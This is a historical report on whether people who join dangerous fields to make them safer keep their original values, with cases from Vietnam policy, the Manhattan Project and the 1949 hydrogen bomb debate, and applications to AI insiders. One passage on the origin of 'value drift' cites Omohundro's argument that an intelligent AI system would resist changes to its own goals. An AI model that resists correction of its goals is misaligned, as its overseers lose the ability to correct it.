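# Do people who enter dangerous fields to shape them keep their original values? The record in nuclear physics, biology and AI

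## What would count as keeping one's values

In this report, an insider is someone who joins a dangerous field or institution at least partly to make its results safer or better. Physicists joined the atomic bomb project of the Second World War because they feared that Germany would get the weapon first. Many founders and employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have said that they went into AI to make it safe. An insider's original values are whatever that person wanted to achieve or prevent on entering. The case for joining usually assumes that people who have gained influence after ten years will still want to use it for the purpose they had when they joined.

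A chemist might join a weapons programme to keep it within bounds and, ten years later, be running the production line. A milder and shorter real case comes from Washington in the 1960s. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968) looked back on five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. By early 1965 he had growing doubts about American policy in Vietnam, which he confided to a colleague and to one of the highest figures in the administration. That September he prepared *Why Vietnam*, the White House pamphlet that put the government's case to the public. He fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title. Thomson is an imperfect example because he had not entered government to prevent that war. But he is unusually frank about what happens to doubters who stay, and his account contains traces of all four possible explanations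 for a career like the chemist's.

### Four explanations and the evidence for each

Value drift is a change in what a person ultimately cares about, or in how much weight it gets, that the earlier self would not have endorsed. Detecting it requires letters, diaries or statements from both before and after the person entered the field. The sign to look for is a concern that has disappeared even where the person could have voiced it safely, so private papers are better evidence than speeches. One route is socialisation, in which people take on the values, feelings and vocabulary of the group they have joined. Thomson thought that phrases like "body count", spoken in quiet, thick-carpeted rooms, bred detachment from the war. He remembered an Assistant Secretary of State settling how heavily to bomb with the words "our orchestration should be mainly violins, but with periodic touches of brass".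 Vocabulary alone is weak evidence, because people can pick up the words without the feeling. Thomson's reaction after leaving is more informative. Back at Harvard, he was shocked to realise that his students were potentially some of the numbers on the planners' charts. Some of his concern had apparently faded in Washington and then returned, so even a real change of feeling need not be permanent.

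In a belief change, a person's aims stay the same but their view of a risk, a method or a rival changes. Beliefs about rivals are especially important in dangerous fields because of the race argument, which holds that one should build the dangerous thing because someone less careful will otherwise build it first. The evidence to look for is what people do when their original reason no longer holds. Joseph Rotblat, for instance, left the bomb project after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. Those who stay need a new reason, and it may be a good one, but there is cause for suspicion when new reasons keep arriving and all of them support carrying on. Thomson recalled that in late 1964 some planners expected six weeks of air strikes to bring North Vietnam to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if they did not, the answer was four more weeks. He included himself in the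 criticism, saying that through 1965 and 1966 he and others kept telling themselves that a conference was six months away. These beliefs were sincere, but they were also convenient, which makes them harder to distinguish from value drift, because a person who cares slightly less about a harm may look slightly less hard for evidence of it.

The third explanation is constrained conduct. Insiders keep their values but act against them, or stay silent about them, because of orders, secrecy, contracts or fear of loss. Thomson described a version that requires no threats, the "effectiveness" trap. Officials let one issue go so that colleagues will still listen to them on the next, and because there is always a next issue, they may never object.

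When a job constrains how people act, the natural test of their values is what they say after they leave. A former aide on the National Security Council staff, almost certainly Thomson, wrote in the Los Angeles Times (1993) that he left quietly in the fall of 1966 and took nine months to start denouncing the policy from his Harvard post. He also recalled that Anthony Lake left Henry Kissinger's staff over the 1970 invasion of Cambodia, quietly at first, and was soon writing and working for anti-war candidates. Both men had evidently kept their objections while in the job.

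Silence after leaving is much harder to interpret. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who oversaw the escalation in Vietnam, knew as early as 1967 that the war was unwinnable, according to *The Remonstrating Official*, an article from AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats. McNamara later explained that he had kept quiet out of respect for President Johnson. But he also kept quiet while Richard Nixon was president and he was running the World Bank. An outsider could not have told whether his silence came from loyalty, embarrassment or a loss of concern.

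The last possibility is composition change, in which a group's values shift because people join or leave, not because any individual changes. Thomson writes that the anti-communist purges of the McCarthy years had stripped the State Department's Far Eastern bureau of its best China experts, and that the Kennedy administration made virtually no effort to bring them back. Later, as the Vietnam War grew, "can-do guys" replaced the Vietnam specialists, who had become increasingly pessimistic. These changes would have hardened the bureau's outlook even if nobody in it changed their mind. Personnel records can reveal composition change if they show who left, when, and what they had thought. But people are not always sorted by opinion. In 1965 Thomson confided his doubts to a can-do guy, who advised him to "steer clear of the whole Vietnam mess". By 1968 the same man held a high post in Vietnam,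 with orders to solve it.

### Where the term "value drift" comes from

The phrase "value drift" began in discussions of machines. Marisa, who interviewed eighteen effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) for an undergraduate thesis, traced it to the rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The worry was that an AI able to rewrite its own code might end up with goals its designers never gave it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would normally resist this, because a goal is more likely to be reached if later versions of the system still pursue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had made a similar point about people a couple of years earlier, writing that someone who does not want people to die would not knowingly swallow a pill that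 made murder enjoyable. The person in his example judges the pill by the values they hold before taking it, and the definition of value drift above adopts the same standard.

Effective altruists narrowed the term when they applied it to people. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey defines it as becoming less motivated over time to do altruistic things, and does not count a switch from one cause or method to another. *Value drift*, a short entry on the rationalist forum LessWrong, uses the term more loosely and applies it to both people and AI systems. Its example for people is a change in someone's beliefs caused by experience, which is not a change of values under the distinctions drawn above.

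Some effective altruists have objected that the borrowed term "drift" makes something ordinary sound sinister. If someone plans to go to the gym but works late and ends up on the sofa, most people would call that a change of priorities or a failure to follow through, not a change in the person's deepest goals. The critics add that the word implies a loss of control, and that effective altruists rarely apply it to someone who becomes more altruistic.

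The objection has some merit, and Marisa's thesis answers part of it by distinguishing kinds of change. In lifestyle drift, a person's behaviour changes, often because of circumstances, but their values do not. When values do change, a person may lose one, gain one or rank one lower than before. The last is probably the most common in a long career, and it is hard to detect because the person can still truthfully profess every value they started with. It still counts as value drift if their earlier self would have objected to the new ranking. A disarmament advocate who now ranks the laboratory's budget above disarmament would probably meet that test, while a new parent who has less time for a cause usually would not.

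A change in values isn't bad in itself. A newcomer's values may be narrow or naive, and work inside an institution can correct them, as when someone who arrived caring only about a national victory comes to care about civilians on the other side. Most people would call that an improvement, even though the earlier self might not have endorsed it. Marisa points out that such changes are hard to judge from within, because people consider their own values good more or less by definition. It also helps to ask how general the value is. Marisa cites *Some Do Care*, a study of "moral exemplars" by Anne Colby and William Damon, in which people who stayed morally motivated all their lives kept a broad aim of helping others while changing their minds about how to do it. An insider who has abandoned the methods of ten years ago may likewise have kept the aim behind them.

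### Leaving, objecting and sorting

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the source of the usual terms for two responses to an institution one disagrees with, "exit" for leaving and "voice" for objecting from within. The two can work against each other. If the parents who complain most about a public school move their children elsewhere, the school loses its critics, and its officials may welcome that. Loyalty holds people back from leaving, and those who stay may keep objecting or may stay silent. Jeremy Adelman's *Listen Closely*, which marked the book's fiftieth anniversary, gives the example of General James Mattis, who spent two years as Donald Trump's defense secretary in profound disagreement with the president's foreign policy before he resigned.

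Neither response gives a direct reading of a person's values. People stay because they agree, because they hope to prevent something worse, or because they need the income. Thomson suspected that American officials seldom resign in protest partly because, unlike ministers in a parliamentary system, they have no back bench to return to. He also described how voice can continue for years and lose its force. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues made him the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given the opposing case a full hearing. Meanwhile, the escalation continued. Ball's objections are good evidence that he kept his view, but not that keeping it changed anything, although Thomson allows that matters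 might have got worse faster without him.

Exit also changes the group that remains. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider built a general model of organisations on this idea, the attraction-selection-attrition model. People apply to organisations that suit them, organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out to fit badly leave. Over time the staff become more alike, and the founders have a lasting influence on who joins and stays. If the model is right, an institution can appear to have changed its members' values when it has mostly selected and kept people who already shared its own. Much of this may happen before the first day of work, through self-selection, as people choose jobs that already fit their values. It is unclear how strong self-selection is. An early test, *Do People Make the Place?*, studied people who had job offers from two organisations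 and accepted one. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured.

A group's values can also move away from those of the people who founded or first joined it. *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay* describes asking effective altruists what would make them leave, and a couple mentioned a change in the movement's own values. The writer found this odd at the time, but less so after watching the movement grow for six years. When a group's values have changed, someone who leaves may have kept their original values.

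### What the historical record leaves out

Historians know most about insiders who became famous, often by doing something dramatic such as resigning or building the weapon. Archives keep a laboratory director's letters but seldom those of an ordinary engineer, whose concern may have faded slowly or not at all. This gap is hard to fill even when the subjects are alive. Marisa asked the eighteen interviewees to refer others who had withdrawn from the movement or left it. Only two of the people they suggested committed to an interview, and both were still substantially involved.

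Memoirs raise a different difficulty, because people write them after they know how things turned out. Thomson was an open critic of the war when he published in April 1968, and the story of the question mark is his own account of himself. *Hirschman's Choice* (2014), an essay on Hirschman as an anti-fascist exile, warns that biographers are vulnerable too, both to their subjects' after-the-fact explanations and to their own liking for heroic or demonic stories, which hide mixed motives. Even a dull letter from the year a person entered the field is therefore better evidence of their original values than an account written thirty years later.

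Nobody can observe how the same person's values would have changed outside the institution. A physicist who cares less about disarmament at forty-five than at twenty-five might have cared just as little after twenty years as a schoolteacher. Studies that measure people before and after they enter a job, and compare them with similar people who went elsewhere, give better evidence of whether the job changed their values than any biography can.

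### How far nuclear history bears on AI

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of scientists who joined a field in order to steer it, which invites comparison with AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. They commonly justify the comparison by noting that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. They also list large differences. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, it develops faster, private companies lead it whereas governments controlled early nuclear work, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Some of the works also caution that history offers no counterfactuals and that the atomic bomb is a single case with a possibly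 biased record. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it can supply concepts and warnings even if the two cases are not similar enough to justify copying policies.

Those works are about governance, and the differences do not all matter equally for the values of individual insiders. Company ownership changes the constraints on them. A physicist at Los Alamos worked under military secrecy for a government at war, whereas an AI researcher works under a private contract and can leave to join or found a competitor. Leaving is easier, but it may do less to slow the work. The lack of agreement about risk has more effect on the evidence, because an AI researcher who stops worrying may have changed values or may have been persuaded by one side of a live dispute, and outsiders cannot settle the matter by pointing to an event like Hiroshima. The closest nuclear parallel is the period between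 the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists also had to act on a danger that nobody had yet seen. Hatz describes a study by Katja Grace of Leó Szilárd, who tried in those years to alert policymakers and to persuade other physicists to keep fission research secret. Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous at best.

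## 1939 to 1945: the bomb meant to deter Hitler

Leo Szilard was trying to keep fission research secret while urging the American government to take the idea of a bomb seriously. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had left Germany within days of the Reichstag fire in 1933 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London that September. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. Gest holds Szilard primarily responsible for getting the American project started in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, his memoir of working on the bomb as a young chemist.

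Other émigrés, among them Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe, Eugene Wigner and James Franck, joined what became the Manhattan Project for the same reason. Makhijani (1995) writes in *“Always” the target?* that they knew how good German physicists were and regarded an atomic bomb in Hitler's hands as the ultimate catastrophe. Einstein gave up a lifetime's pacifism to support building the bomb. In *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, Lamperti (2012) thinks with hindsight that the Allies might have done better not to build it, but cannot see how anyone could have justified that choice in 1940 or 1941.

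Not everyone joined the bomb project out of fear of Germany. Robert Christy, a physicist quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight* on why people joined, found the work more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week. He would also have followed Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of the Los Alamos laboratory, more or less anywhere. Because people like Christy had no anti-German purpose to lose, the test of whether scientists kept their original values is what those who joined because of Germany did from late 1944, when that reason no longer applied.

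Fear of Germany did not bring everyone into the bomb project. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission and had fled Germany in 1938, was invited in 1943 to work at Los Alamos with her nephew Otto Frisch. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", according to Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, which cites Ruth Sime's biography. The Wire Science describes her refusal as moral.

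Isidor Rabi turned down Oppenheimer's offer to become associate director at Los Alamos mainly because he thought other work mattered more, whereas Meitner had ruled out working on the bomb at all. Rabi was working on radar and believed that the Allies could lose the war if they had too little of it. He also had other reasons. His wife did not want to move, and he had disliked bombing ever since he saw pictures of a Japanese raid on Shanghai, although Lamperti notes that he minded it less when Nazis were the ones being bombed. He also told Oppenheimer that he did not want to help make a bomb the culmination of three centuries of physics, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Rabi* (1988). Yet he visited Los Alamos as a consultant, attended the first test, and accepted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a way to end the war quickly.

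### Rotblat's exit

Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. A Polish physicist, he worked out early in 1939 that a bomb might be possible and tried to put the thought out of his mind. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989, he described months of torment over whether to work on it. In August 1939 he took his rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who could find nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein said he would not do such work himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience.

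Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Rotblat did not intend anyone to drop the Allied bomb, even on Germany.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and lodged with James Chadwick, the head of the British team. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes a dinner there that March with General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the eastern front, and he felt the remark was a betrayal of an ally. He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news and sometimes stayed to discuss the arms race between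 East and West that he foresaw after the war. Rotblat had not thought about the bomb in those terms before.

Rotblat also came to doubt that Germany, hard pressed as it was, could build a bomb first, since the Americans were putting enormous resources into theirs and were still far from finishing it. He stayed on in case the Germans found a shortcut. In October 1944, Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat then asked to leave.

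The security officers responded with a thick file alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could refute it because the agents had given dates for conversations they had invented. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged emails with Rotblat, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the officers threatened to arrest him if he did. The agreed explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

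This story calls for caution, because Rotblat first published it forty years later and his versions of Groves's remark differ. In 1985 he gave the gist and admitted that the exact words might have been different. In 1989 he had Groves calling the defeat of the Russians one purpose of the project. In another interview, which Lamperti quotes, he had Groves calling it "the whole purpose" and said he remembered the words to that day. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) reports the argument of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat's own side pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and a diplomatic row over French scientists gave Chadwick a reason to remove non-British members from the British team. According to Brown, Rotblat also spent some years after the war teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British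 atomic programme.

Wellerstein still regards Rotblat's convictions as obvious and deep, and Rotblat's later life supports that view. He moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. It seems likely that he had a moral reason for leaving and that his departure also suited other people. Bernstein's correspondence with him helps to explain why he stayed for some eight months after the dinner. He decided to leave because of the news about Germany, not the remark about the Soviets. On that evidence he is a clear case of belief change, and his silence about it was constrained conduct.

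### What the others told him

Rotblat could not discuss his departure with anyone after he announced it, but he pieced together from earlier and later conversations why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and would join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others meant to wait until the war was over, because they accepted that the bomb could save many American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

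The people who feared for their careers showed constrained conduct. Those who stayed because of Japan had found a new reason, which could reflect a change in their beliefs about how to save lives or in what they were willing to do. The contented majority may never have had a purpose that Germany's failure could undermine. If so, they were not insiders in the sense used here. Composition change explains very little at Los Alamos, because hardly anyone left.

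Rotblat suspected something close to value drift. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said that many colleagues came to accept using the bomb after they learned how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners. He put this down to a psychology of war, in which people abandon their moral values. He did not claim to be immune, and wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

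### Putting the question off

A scientist can postpone a moral question without being dishonest. When his original reason for the work weakens, he puts the question off until a later event, such as the test or the end of the war. This seems sensible, since everyone will know more by then. Meanwhile the work continues, and other people make the decisions he hoped to influence.

The first test, called Trinity, took place near Alamogordo in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Anyone who waited for the test therefore had three weeks before the bombing. Even that overstates the time they had, because the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had formed to advise on nuclear policy, had already agreed on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible.

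Robert Wilson, who headed the research division at Los Alamos, tried to raise the question early. He had been a pacifist before the war, and when Oppenheimer was recruiting him, he asked why the Russians were not involved. In a 1982 interview (*Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), he recalled putting up notices early in 1945 for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that army intelligence would make trouble for him, but then attended and dominated the discussion. About twenty people argued in a cold building over why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was virtually won.

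Oppenheimer answered that the delegates to the United Nations' founding conference, due to open in San Francisco on 25 April, would design the peace badly if they did not know that such a weapon existed. The scientists also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it. They agreed that they should build it and show it to the world.

Wilson later called this a "rationalization". The argument was serious and appealed to what people like Wilson cared about, but it was a new reason for doing what they were already doing. It also depended on having a bomb to demonstrate by the time the conference opened. When the conference opened, the bomb was still nearly three months away, but the work continued.

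Wilson continued to press Oppenheimer for a demonstration in an uninhabited place, and the news of Hiroshima left him intensely depressed. Lamperti has collected his later reflections. "Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day," Wilson recalled. Given everything he believed in, he would have liked to stop, and he could not understand why he had not. In a commemoration of Trinity, he wrote that Germany's defeat had never prompted him to re-examine his involvement and that, as far as he knew, none of his friends had raised the question. He regretted not leaving. He did not know that Rotblat had left. His account is hard to reconcile with a meeting called to discuss almost exactly that question. Perhaps the group felt in May that it had already settled the matter, or his memory was at fault.

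Wilson's values seem to have survived. After the war he returned to his pacifism and refused any involvement in secret projects. The best explanation for his staying is that his beliefs changed when a persuasive superior convinced him that the world needed to see the bomb, a view he later abandoned.

### Absorption in the work

Richard Feynman joined the bomb project at Los Alamos as a young theorist because the Germans were a danger. He told the BBC, rather ruefully, that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). Once he had started, he worked for success, as people do on any project, and when Germany lost, it did not occur to him to reconsider. He judged this failure to be immoral.

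Someone may join a project for a moral reason, but the work then consists of technical tasks with their own deadlines and satisfactions, which they can do without thinking about that reason. If the reason stops being true, the work goes on as before, so nothing in it prompts them to reconsider.

None of the four explanations fits Feynman very well. He knew that Germany had been defeated, nobody was forcing him to carry on, and he later condemned himself by the value he had started with. He seems to have kept that value but stopped checking his work against it, which looks the same as value drift to an observer while it lasts.

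A comparison of two sites gives some support to the idea that workload kept scientists from questioning the project. Byers describes scientists at Los Alamos rushing to finish the bomb, with few questioning whether to go on. At the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had largely solved its main problems, work had slowed and scientists had begun to discuss the post-war world. Most of the organised dissent started there. But workload may not have been the main difference, because Szilard and Franck worked in Chicago, and Gest found that Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition at Los Alamos.

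### A change of purpose that the scientists could not see

On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, a small group of officials and officers at the top of the project, discussed where to use the first bomb. According to the minutes, which Makhijani quotes, members generally favoured a concentration of Japanese warships in the harbour at Truk, in the Pacific. If the bomb failed to explode there, it would sink in deep water. The committee also thought that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. German expertise had brought the scientists into the project, and the planners treated it as a reason to prefer another target.

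Other evidence also suggests that Japan was the expected target. Later in 1943 the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, an aircraft that the Air Force never intended to use in Europe. When Roosevelt and Churchill discussed using the bomb in September 1944, the summary of their meeting mentioned only Japan. In April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani admits that the evidence is fragmentary and that the 1943 discussion, held when the bomb was still a distant prospect, was a "blue-sky exercise". None of this amounts to a formal decision to spare Germany.

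The scientists did not know about it. Makhijani presented the minutes to several of them in 1995. Bethe, who had run the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, was amazed. He had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, had thought the same in 1944.

A few people got some idea of what the planners were thinking, as Rotblat did at Chadwick's table. Samuel Goudsmit was scientific head of Alsos, the intelligence mission that established how little progress the Germans had made. Lamperti writes that early in 1945 he told an army major it was wonderful that the Americans would not have to use their own bomb. The major replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it. In a record of a conversation that March, which Byers quotes, Groves wrote that he and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat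 would remove the element of a race but not "the necessity for going ahead". Officials also had institutional reasons to continue. James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, warned Roosevelt the same month that failure would bring relentless investigation and criticism.

Secrecy of this kind can turn scientists' work against their purposes without changing their values. Officials can change what the project is for while the scientists, who aren't told, go on believing that it serves the aim they joined for. Groves kept information in compartments, did not share the Alsos findings with Los Alamos, and let Rotblat leave only under a false explanation. Each measure removed an occasion on which others might have reconsidered. Makhijani asks how many would have quit had they known about Japan in 1943, and concedes that nobody can know. But secrecy cannot excuse what happened after 8 May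 1945. Germany's surrender was public, and by Wilson's account the laboratory did not slow down.

### Dissent from inside

Szilard stayed on the project after Germany ceased to be a threat, but he began trying to change what the government would do with the bomb. In March 1945 he prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt about the dangers of nuclear weapons after the war, and Einstein again wrote a letter to get him a hearing. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memorandum to Byrnes. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable.

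James Franck and six colleagues in Chicago, including Szilard and Seaborg, finished the Franck Report on 11 June. They argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, it would lose public support throughout the world, start an arms race and spoil the chances of an agreement to control the weapon. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area instead. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent the report to Stimson with a covering memo that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken its effect.

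Compton also sat on the scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee, along with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. A few days later the panel acknowledged in its reply that scientists disagreed. It said those who favoured a purely technical demonstration hoped to outlaw atomic weapons. Others wanted to save American lives, and thought military use would improve the international outlook because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The four men said they were closer to this second view. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

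The Interim Committee had reached the same conclusion two weeks before, so the Franck Report was probably too late. The record does not show that Oppenheimer had abandoned his values. His advice in June is consistent with what he had told Wilson's meeting, that the world had to see the bomb, and Byers finds it unclear where his sympathies lay. Compton's position is clearer. He believed in American control of the weapon, and in 1946 he proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs. His differences with Franck were political, and nothing suggests that the project had created them.

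In July 1945 Compton had Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff remaining in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
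| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

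Only 19 of the 150 ruled out any military use in the war, and only 23 wanted the most effective use without conditions. The most popular option was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an attack on a real target. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who worked under Groves, added its votes to those for the option above it and concluded that 61 per cent favoured military use. Fifteen years later *U.S. News and World Report* added them to those for the option below it and found 72 per cent in favour of a demonstration first. The poll is good evidence that many Chicago scientists still cared how the government used their work, but it cannot show whether they cared more or less than when they joined, because nobody had polled them then.

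Szilard drafted a petition to President Truman. In a covering letter to colleagues at other sites (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he pointed out that people were blaming ordinary Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and that scientists who kept quiet would have less excuse. In the final version, dated 17 July (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*), the signers began by explaining that they had until recently feared an atomic attack on the United States, but that Germany's defeat had ended that danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

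Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the petition. Gest, who signed at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, later went through the files in the National Archives and counted about 150 signatures on the various versions, 67 of them from Oak Ridge. Szilard's colleagues had pressed him to use official channels, so he gave the papers to Compton. Groves sent them through Nichols and himself, and they reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad. Stimson's assistant put them in a secret file. A 1946 War Department memorandum gave as reasons that the authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had adequate opportunity to speak through the scientific panel.

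The army kept the petition secret until 1958. Gene Dannen, who has published it with the signers' names and jobs, found two later lists in the same file. They sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and in many cases give the date they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. If so, the colleagues who told Rotblat they feared for their careers had good reason.

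Szilard wanted scientists to be on record against using the bomb on cities, though he had not expected to change the decision. Of the people who first pressed for the bomb, he left the best evidence from the time that his original purpose, preventing a nuclear catastrophe, survived. He thought the danger came from Germany in 1939, and by 1945 from an arms race that his own side was about to begin.

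Teller, by contrast, wrote to Szilard on 4 July that he had decided to do nothing (*Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, 1945). He said he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the things they were working on were too terrible for any protest to save their souls. He had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me", and no sense of duty could have made him do so against his inclinations. He would quit if Szilard convinced him, but he wasn't convinced. He thought no agreement would outlaw a decisive weapon, so the only hope was to make people see that another war would be fatal, and for that purpose use in combat "might even be the best thing". He also didn't think that happening to have built the bomb entitled scientists to a say in its use.

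By his own account, then, Teller was not trying to steer the work, so he had no such purpose that could have drifted. Self-selection for interesting work describes him better than any of the four explanations. Later in life he sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. *Martian Perspectives* (2012) recounts this claim and contrasts it with his letter replying to Szilard. Without that letter, a biographer might have concluded that Teller had objected on grounds of conscience and that Oppenheimer had silenced him.

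### Staying as a considered judgement

Many of the people who stayed felt no need to explain themselves. Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist in Chicago and at the Hanford plutonium works, said she had no regrets, and that in a war to the death people do not stand around asking whether it is right. There is also a more careful case for staying. In June 1945 American troops were still fighting on Okinawa, and commanders planned to invade the main Japanese islands on 1 November, with massive loss of life expected. A physicist who had joined to help win the war, and not only to forestall Hitler, had as good a reason to work that summer as two years before. Even Rabi, who had turned the job down, accepted the result. People who stayed could also still object. Insiders wrote the Franck Report and the petition, while Rotblat was back in Britain, bound to silence, and the news of Hiroshima surprised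 him.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the bombs or an invasion. Historians still dispute this, and the scientists could not have read the survey in time, so it is fairer to ask whether they weighed the matter on what they knew. The members of the scientific panel did, as did Teller and the scientists who voted in Chicago, whatever one thinks of their answers. It is harder to defend Wilson and Feynman this way, because they could have pointed to the war with Japan but said instead that they had not thought about the matter when Germany fell.

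## 1945 to 1995: the hydrogen bomb and the scientists who advised governments

In 1945, the scientists who questioned the use of the bomb had to send their objections through officials who did not want to hear them. After the war, officials began asking some of the same scientists for advice. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over American nuclear work from the army. His lawyer later estimated that government boards and committees took up about half of Oppenheimer's working time after 1945.

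The hardest question they faced was whether to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which would use the fusion of light nuclei to produce a far larger explosion than the bombs of 1945. Oppenheimer had been interested in it since 1942. Between the first atomic test and Hiroshima, he asked General Groves whether Los Alamos should work on it next, and in 1947 and 1948 his committee encouraged the laboratory to study it. He recalled this at his security hearing in 1954 (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Polenberg, 2002). After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build the super.

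### The advice of October 1949

Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) called for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme for the super. They thought such a programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and they expected the weapon to devastate hundreds of square miles. They wrote that nobody could confine it to military targets, so using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

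They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard president James Conant, wanted it to renounce the weapon unconditionally. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote. They argued that building it would not deter the Russians from building one, that the existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with, and that the United States could, by holding back, set an example that limited "the totality of war".

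Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language and made a more conditional proposal. They called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

President Truman overruled the committee at the end of January 1950. Oppenheimer testified to Congress shortly before the announcement, when he already knew what Truman had decided. He later described his testimony as "a piece of exposition", meant to explain the committee's reasons after the decision had gone against it.

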